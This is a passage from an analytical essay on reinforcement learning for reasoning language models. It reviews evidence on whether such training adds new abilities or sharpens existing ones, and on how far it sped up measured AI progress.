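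It is easier to argue that R1-Zero combined known techniques in a new way than that the techniques themselves were new, though STaR had already combined a pretrained model, written reasoning, an answer key and an approximate policy gradient in 2022. R1-Zero added several attempts per question, a penalty for failures and continuous training of one model. All three were already standard practice in reinforcement learning.

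The evidence best supports the view that the discovery was about scale. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, also describes reinforcement learning as an older technique that has "finally worked" for general-purpose language models. Such a discovery can still be hard to make. Brown said that o1 followed years of research, much of which failed, and Akkaya, another member of the team, had originally expected robotics to be the way to AGI. R1 makes the discovery look slightly easier than it was, because DeepSeek published it after OpenAI had shown that the result was possible, and knowing that an expensive experiment will succeed helps the next company a great deal.

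Researchers knew before 2024 that the question was open. Zelikman and colleagues had recommended that future work look more closely at the link between STaR and reinforcement learning. The answer was therefore a known unknown by Christiano's definition.

### Predictions made before o1

Some people expected a development of this kind. In 2016, Christiano named reinforcement learning as the likely route to superhuman prosaic AGI, and Amodei says a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 also included it among the things to scale. Neither statement was a forecast that it would be the next source of gains for language models. Brown came closer in July 2023, when he joined OpenAI and announced that he would look for a general version of the thinking time that had helped game programs so much.

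The most detailed prediction is from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the path to AGI that a former OpenAI researcher published in June 2024, three months before o1-preview (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Aschenbrenner argued that pretraining would run short of text and that progress would stall "without something new". He wanted an equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play for language models. He also described a "test-time compute overhang": models could use only hundreds of tokens productively when they might use millions. He suggested that "perhaps a small amount of RL" would teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search for solutions. In a footnote, he added that this would take a new kind of training, because the internet contains hardly any records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work.

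That is close to a description of o1, and it named both axes. It was less accurate about amounts. Aschenbrenner used the trade-off between training and test-time compute that Jones had measured in Hex, and suggested that ten thousand times more test-time compute might help as much as a thousand times more pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so an hour's work would take 6,000 tokens and a month's work around a million. The Decoder reported later figures from the UK AI Security Institute that put an hour's work in the millions of tokens. Some of that gap comes from counting text again each time a model rereads it, but that probably doesn't account for all of a several-hundred-fold difference. The estimate of a "small amount" of reinforcement learning was right for R1-Zero but didn't stay right for long, at least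 at xAI.

Aschenbrenner may have known something that outsiders didn't. He had worked at OpenAI until that spring, and Brown said that its leadership had been convinced for some time that something in this direction had to work. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's predictions, counts the one about test-time compute as a success and answers the objection about inside knowledge by saying that the idea was not yet the consensus inside the labs. That is only a partial answer, because a prediction can draw on inside knowledge without a consensus. But Aschenbrenner's published argument relied on AlphaGo, Jones's paper and Quiet-STaR, all of them public, so an outsider could have made the same case, though perhaps with less confidence. He also saw a real chance that progress would stall for lack of data.

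The mistaken forecasts were mostly unstated assumptions. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord wrote that the continual growth of pretraining, which people had taken to be permanent, may have been just one era of AI development. Laws made in that era reflect the assumption. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* points out that the EU's AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that an American executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. By the 6ND rule, DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning adds only 0.6 × 10²⁴. R1, which DeepSeek claimed was on par with o1, therefore fell well below both thresholds, partly because its pretraining was efficient and partly because reinforcement learning added so few operations.

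Forecasts of AGI changed little after the launch of o3. According to *Scaling inference*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Metaculus's date for "strong AGI" moved about one year earlier, to mid-2031, and Manifold's moved from 2030 to 2029. The Metaculus date had drifted between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year change is hard to distinguish from its usual movement. Forecasters may have kept their dates about the same because they already expected developers to find something else to scale, or because they thought o1 and o3 were unimportant.

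## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

R1-Zero could learn from reward only because its base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model nothing new and only made it use its existing abilities more reliably. That would still be valuable, because users would not have to search through many answers to find a correct one. But pretraining would then limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a developer who reached that limit would have to scale pretraining further. If reinforcement learning can instead produce solutions that the base model could not have found, it is much closer to an independent source of progress.

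### Giving both models hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A single attempt mostly shows what a model tends to do, but even one success in several hundred attempts suggests that the model has the ability in some form. So if reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts each gets.

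For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a version of the 7-billion model specialized for mathematics, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared these models with versions that other groups had already trained by RLVR and released. The tests ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME. The team also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but there the starting point was a fine-tuned model. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

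To estimate pass@k, they generated n answers to each problem, usually between 128 and 1,024, and counted the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a correct one, and it is less noisy than drawing k answers once.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark and in every model family. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

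Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
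| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A hypothetical exam with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Training raises A to 80 percent and lowers B to 0.1 percent, so average pass@1 rises from 11 to about 40 percent. Given 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, and its average pass@256 is 99.7 percent. The trained model always solves A but solves B only 23 percent of the time, so its average is about 61 percent. The base model has the higher average when each model gets nine or more attempts per problem.

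Training can make B harder because the model learns mostly from A. Yue and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem. At a success rate of 2 percent, 85 percent of such groups contain no correct answer, so B usually contributes nothing to the update. The updates from A still change parameters that the model uses on B, and they can make the rare approach that solves B even less likely because correct answers to B seldom reinforce it.

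The losses in the real experiment were much smaller than in this example, and at step 150 they were barely visible. Five other training algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on the new problems between 67.0 and 69.7 percent. It is therefore safer to conclude that this training failed to expand what the model could solve than that it did serious damage. Results on the 2024 AIME support that conclusion. One 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

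A comparison with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, suggests that pass@k can detect new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. But R1 got its own skill partly from reinforcement learning. Either reinforcement learning produced the patterns that R1 passed on, or DeepSeek's far larger base model already had them. Experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters can't show which.

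The developers of many of the trained models, by contrast, concluded from their own tests that reinforcement learning does add abilities. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes the training as "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement".

### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would answer a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time, so success on this exam at large k (the number of attempts per problem) may have little to do with mathematical ability.

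Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each chain several times. By ordinary pass@k, which checks only the answer, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was clearest on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

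They also explain why a reward for answers alone should favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of chains that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. With many attempts per problem, the average advantages are

sound chains: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound chains: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so sound chains become more common. But the argument needs some sound chains to start with. If p is zero, there is nothing to reinforce. It shows how reinforcement learning can bring out good reasoning that a base model seldom produces, which Yue and colleagues would accept.

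Yue and colleagues had also anticipated the problem of lucky answers. They read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest arithmetic problems it solved, those it got right less than 5 percent of the time, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for 5 of the 6 they could judge. These samples are tiny. Programming provides better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too. Lucky answers probably account for a good part of the base models' success on the AIME, but much less of it elsewhere.

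### Training for longer

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one subject, usually mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. To keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, they penalized drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically updated that copy, as DeepSeek had done for R1. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, even when sampled many times.

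*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the later version of the ProRL model with its starting model, problem by problem. Four of the eight researchers had worked on ProRL, so this is not an independent replication, but they had little reason to make ProRL look worse than it was. They gave both models the same number of attempts, up to 8,192 in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Of 3,404 problems, both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

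Some of this disagreement would arise by chance. A model that averages one success in 8,192 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 8,192 tries, so two identical models would disagree on such a problem nearly half the time. But chance should produce as many gains as losses, so the surplus of losses is probably real, and some of the 48 gains may be luck.

Results on individual puzzles varied widely:

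- On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts.
- On a task of counting animals' legs, the trained model led by 28 to 4 percent with one attempt and trailed by 30 to 40 percent with 1,024.
- On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

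Liu, Diao and colleagues were therefore right that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities, but this was rare. As their argument would predict, 39 of the 48 gains fell outside mathematics. The starting point also complicates the comparison, because DeepSeek had already trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions. Both models may therefore have had whatever abilities reinforcement learning added to R1 from the beginning.

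In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained one base model in two ways on the same dataset. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.8 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the version trained by supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning version scored 55.2 percent, below both the fine-tuned version at 66.9 percent and the base model at 63.2 percent. Like the distillation result, this suggests that training on examples can expand the range of problems a model can solve more easily than reinforcement learning can.

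### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checks in RLVR, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, improved little or got worse.

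Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model that scored higher after training on them must already have had most of what it needed. Researchers still disagree about how the random rewards brought out this existing ability.

One explanation for why random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math is that algorithms like GRPO limit each update. They stop rewarding a change in a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by a set proportion, such as 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11 percent before reaching 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, but it can fall to the lower limit of 0.72. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this would strengthen an existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. According to later work reviewed in *Checking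 the Checkers*, the effect is too small to matter, some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards, and the gains come from the strength of the model.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Prompt format could also explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to it, so the choice of prompt can shift the baseline from which researchers measure gains.

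*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much dormant ability a model has. In one experiment, the prompts were strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Including the instruction changed the results sharply, even though neither the random tokens nor the rewards contained anything to learn from.

A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is poor evidence that reward taught it anything, because the base model may have memorized part of the test. The research on pass@k has the same problem, since it relied heavily on Qwen models. If a base model has memorized some answers, hundreds of attempts give it hundreds of chances to recall them, and it will seem able to solve more problems than it can. But in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, a Llama base model also overtook its RL-trained version when given enough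 attempts, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Random rewards also did little for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, which suggests that correct rewards do help on problems a model has not seen.

### Evidence from 2026

Tang and colleagues repeated the test while training their trillion-parameter model, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the early period "discovery" and the later one "sharpening", and suggest that each side of the dispute was right about a different stage of training.

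This is good evidence that the range of solvable problems can grow during reinforcement learning. "Discovery" may be too strong a word, though, because Tang and colleagues describe the newly found patterns as dormant since pretraining and call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot exceed. They also raised the maximum answer length in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during this stage of training, so some of the early growth may have come from the model learning to write long enough answers.

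Chess makes this easier to study because each position has a limited number of legal moves, and a program can estimate how likely a model is to play each one. If reinforcement learning only sharpened these probabilities, it would raise them all to the same power greater than 1 and rescale them to total 100 percent. With a power of 2, moves at 60, 30 and 10 percent would go to 78, 20 and 2 percent. The order would stay the same, and if the correct move were third, the model would play it less often.

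Shen and colleagues found that training sharpened their models on average, but that sharpening described the changes only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. This mixture helps explain why pass@16 hardly changed in their larger models. The models also learned to consider more alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

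The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning created an ability that was missing after pretraining, because its baseline was the model after supervised fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues describe the low-probability moves as "nearly absent", but 5 percent is not very rare. Even a move with a 4 percent probability turns up at least once in 16 attempts about 48 percent of the time. However, a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, and the chance of getting three 4 percent moves right in one attempt is 1 in 15,625. Raising the probability of several rare moves at once can therefore make a practically unsolvable puzzle solvable.

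*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to showing when reinforcement learning adds abilities. Its experiments controlled what the models saw in pretraining, which nobody can do with a commercial model. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 by up to 42 percent when the tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining. It brought no gain when pretraining had already covered the tasks or when the tasks were far beyond it. An extra stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning helped on the hardest tasks.

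This would reconcile many of the earlier results. Qwen models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, so reinforcement learning has little new to discover on standard mathematics tests, while most of ProRL's gains came on other tasks. It would also mean that an experiment's result depends as much on the choice of problems as on the training method. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies how the starting model determines which longer strategies reinforcement learning can later select and consolidate. It uses another controlled setting, in which each training example contains a single elementary step.

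### What solved open problems can show

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so results from the best systems also matter. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reported in September 2026 that models had solved open mathematical problems that year. A model could not have memorized a solution that nobody had published, which removes one of the main difficulties with older tests.

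Such a result shows that the complete system can produce something new, but not which part of the system was responsible. To isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, someone would have to give the base model the same tools, number of attempts and proof checking. The leading American companies do not release their base models, so outsiders can't run that comparison.

Solving an open problem is also closer to pass@k than to pass@1, because one correct proof is enough however many attempts fail. A base model given very many attempts and a reliable proof checker might have found the same proof. A new proof also wouldn't necessarily contradict the "rigid upper bound" that Tang and colleagues describe, since it could combine techniques that are all old. A proof that depended on a technique found nowhere in the pretraining text would be harder to reconcile with that bound, but even then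 someone would have to rule out that the base model could invent the technique.

### How many attempts should count

A language model gives every possible token some probability above zero, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, it has some chance of producing any finite text that the rules of generation allow. In that sense a base model can already prove any theorem that has a written proof, and so can a network with random parameters. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

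Many abilities would appear in a base model only after more than a thousand attempts, but fewer than an astronomical number. Suppose a solution needs nine steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will produce the whole solution once in a billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises each step to 90 percent, the model will solve the full problem in 39 percent of its attempts, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

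At 10,000 tokens each, a billion attempts would take 10 trillion tokens, about two-thirds as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and somebody would have to check every answer. No user would say the base model could solve a problem that took this many attempts. Reinforcement learning would probably not find the solution directly either, since R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of including it. The model would have to work up to it through problems just beyond what it could already do. Reinforcement learning has therefore added an ability if the base model is allowed a thousand attempts, but if it is allowed ten billion, the training has made an existing ability take far less computation to use.

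## How large the gain was and whether progress sped up

Reinforcement learning made finished models much better at many tests, whatever its effect on their range of abilities. o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and science, although its reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute. Almost a year after o1's release, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. It has also examined whether overall AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, which is harder to establish because much else changed in the same months.

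### The gain in terms of pretraining compute

To calculate what it calls the compute-equivalent gain, Epoch first collects the benchmark scores and training compute of one company's ordinary models. It fits an S-shaped curve f to them, which gives the expected score for any amount of pretraining compute. It then finds the amount C* at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divides it by the compute C₀ used for the ordinary model that the reasoning model started from:

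gain = C* / C₀, where f(C*) = the reasoning model's score

On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, o1 had a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o. Epoch repeated the calculation for o1-preview and o3, and on two sets of competition mathematics problems. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

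According to Ord, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, so a 10x gain is worth about half a step. Epoch thought the gain was plausibly larger, "at least on these benchmarks", than those from mixtures of experts or the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The qualification matters because all three benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and reasoning models do best on such tests. Epoch also thought the gain was similar in size to many earlier post-training improvements, though perhaps more general.

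Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch could try to separate the effects of training and thinking time. The two contributed about equally. The gains multiply, so a total of 10x would be about 3.2x from each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the gain credited to training includes some extra thinking. The gain credited to thinking time also depends partly on training.

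Epoch called several features of its method "quite suspicious". It had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and said that OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. It also assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. If Anthropic also improved the data between the two versions, the estimate of the gain from reasoning includes gains from better data. But Epoch also ignored improvements in pretraining when it fitted its curves, which could make the estimate too low.

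The shape of the curve adds more uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary model scores 50 percent and would score 88 percent with ten times the compute. On a standard S-shaped curve, a reasoning model that scores 95 percent has a gain equivalent to about 30 times the compute, and one that scores 98 percent has a gain of about 90 times. A few lucky answers near the top of a test can therefore triple the estimated gain.

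A single figure also treats reasoning as a one-time compute multiplier. If reinforcement learning and test-time compute are scaling axes, the gain should grow as developers scale them up. The Claude results are consistent with this, since versions with larger thinking budgets tended to have larger gains. The 10x figure is therefore best read as the gain at an early stage of this scaling.

Some of the gain was outside mathematics and science. Epoch compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark in its collection for which it had both. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. They were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

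### Two measures of progress over time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on it and GPT-5 has 150. METR's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Both measures have risen faster since 2024. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon doubled every 89 days on data since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. The horizon grows 17-fold in a year at the faster rate and less than fourfold at the slower one.

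The table shows some of the main ECI scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Release | Model | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | no | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | no | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | yes | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | yes | 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | no | 137.6 |
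| August 2025 | GPT-5 | yes | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | yes | 162.5 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, raised the record to 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores differ slightly between editions of the index. For instance, o1 has 142.3 in one and 142.7 in another.

The units of the index are less well defined than those of a time horizon. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ because in both cases the size of an interval depends on the assumptions of the scoring model. An ECI rise from 130 to 136 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 156.

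Time horizons have a different weakness, because METR's tasks are now almost too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's later update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming more difficult.

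### A step, a steeper slope, or both

The ECI record rose by almost 13 points in the six months from June to December 2024, then by about 14 points a year until GPT-6 Astra. This looks like a jump followed by steady growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this impression more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the scores of models released over the following six months. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate.

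In Epoch's September 2026 data, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and the line for other models stood at about 132.6. This 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of roughly 6 points a year. Two years later, the reasoning line was about 20 points above where the old trend would have been. About 5 of those points came from the initial gap, and the other 15 came from faster progress after the release.

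So on Epoch's numbers it was both, and the slope mattered more in the long run. But the slope comparison depends heavily on the old rate of 6 points a year, which averages two very different years. From March 2023 to February 2024, the record barely moved. From February 2024 to February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6. If progress without reasoning models would have continued at 11 points a year, they added only about 3 points a year to the slope.

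Neither year is a clean baseline. GPT-4's score has a 90 percent interval of 120.8 to 130.1, so the first year may look flat partly because GPT-4 was overestimated. Some later non-reasoning models also learned from reasoning models. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there is no non-reasoning group to compare with after that point.

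The step is easier to defend, because companies released both reasoning and non-reasoning models for about five months, so the two can be compared directly. In December 2024, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best non-reasoning model. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 was still 5 points behind o1, although OpenAI had probably trained it with more compute.

### The break in April 2024

Epoch dated the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, which is odd if reasoning models caused it. The entire 90 percent interval for the date, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, falls before the release.

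The April estimate is partly a result of Epoch's method, which fitted two straight lines and required them to meet at the break, so the fitted curve could not jump. If progress did jump in September, the best-fitting curve would have to steepen earlier to reach the higher level in time. Epoch's later pair of lines shows how large this effect can be. They meet in early February 2024 when extended backwards, even though the higher line includes no model from before September. An estimated break in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

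However, some of the early acceleration was real. Before any company had released a reasoning model, the record rose by 3.5 points between the end of February and 20 June 2024, a rate of about 11 points a year. Developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning to train ordinary models, but public information isn't enough to tell.

The timing of the acceleration in METR's data fits reasoning models better, but the evidence that they caused it is weaker. Using an earlier edition of the data, Epoch found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. But o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, while the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released that October, which did not have the same kind of reasoning training, had one of 30 minutes. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so Claude may not have been better. Still, the first reasoning model did not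 stand out on METR's tasks as it did on mathematics exams. The clearer gains came with o1 in December, at 39 minutes, and o3 the next April, at 91 minutes.

### Other possible causes

**More training compute** explains little of the gain at OpenAI. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5's ECI score was 24 points higher. xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower. These compute estimates are rough and leave out the experiments that preceded each model. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs.

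**Better data** is harder to separate from the new axes. In the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 new companies that build tasks for reinforcement learning. They wrote that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites for training agents, often at about $20,000 each. Spending on data clearly rose, but a copy of a food-delivery site that automatically checks an agent's work is of little use for pretraining. Much of this spending went toward scaling reinforcement learning, so subtracting its effect from the gain would be a mistake.

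**Agent software**, which lets a model run code, use tools and try again, improved over the same period. Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, partly tests whether this contributed to the speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without external tools. Epoch found no acceleration on this measure, and one straight line fitted best. Much of the speed-up elsewhere could therefore have depended on tools and repeated attempts. Epoch suggests instead that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change in the trend.

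**The choice of benchmarks** probably exaggerates how general the acceleration was. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which companies chose for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a program scores them all, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also criticizes the small, unrepresentative group of people whose working times set the scale. These objections apply to tasks from before and after 2024, so they don't account for a change in the trend, but they make it risky to assume that models improved as quickly at ordinary office work.

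Epoch acknowledges that several related changes came within a few months, including longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Since it counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, its two lines largely separate earlier models from later ones. They would fit about as well if something else that changed that winter had caused the speed-up. Tillman nevertheless thinks test-time scaling, mostly through long chains of thought learned by RLVR, was the likely cause.

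### Models with the same base

Comparing two models built on the same base gives stronger evidence than a trend line, because the models share their pretraining. The best-documented pair is DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, and R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek made both from DeepSeek-V3-Base and released them 25 days apart. V3 has an ECI score of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7, and their 90 percent intervals don't overlap. The 6.6-point difference is about a year of progress at the old average rate. Epoch estimates that R1's total training compute was less than a fifth higher than V3's.

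Comparing R1 with V3 removes most of the confounders, though it measures the combined effect of everything that changed in R1, including its fine-tuning and longer answers. V3 had also learned from an earlier version of R1, so the full effect of reasoning may be larger. The gain is less certain on METR's measure, where V3 scored 18 minutes and R1 scored 27, with overlapping intervals.

Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. If that is right, OpenAI's models went from 128.8 points with GPT-4o to 150.0 with GPT-5 without new pretraining. That would be more than three years of progress at the old rate, and strong evidence that progress sped up because of reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

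This claim has little support. Kourabi and Patel give no source for it, and OpenAI has not published which base models it used. If Epoch's doubt about o3 is correct, that alone would change the result a good deal. The score rose by about 18 points from the last 2024 version of GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, almost halfway between them, so if OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, about 8 of the 18 points may have come from a better starting model. Even if a shared base were confirmed, the gain could not be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because post-training also includes fine-tuning, and Kourabi and Patel themselves describe OpenAI feeding data from its various projects into an intermediate stage of training.

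Other companies took a different path. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining. They estimate that post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took under 5 percent as much compute as its pretraining, yet the model briefly held the ECI record in spring 2025. So a company with a strong enough base model could reach the top while using relatively little compute on the new axis. By 2026, the contributions were even more mixed. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

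### A second acceleration

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the earlier period began in March 2024, this acceleration is in addition to the one that coincided with reasoning models.

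METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but that METR did not think they could explain how long it has lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

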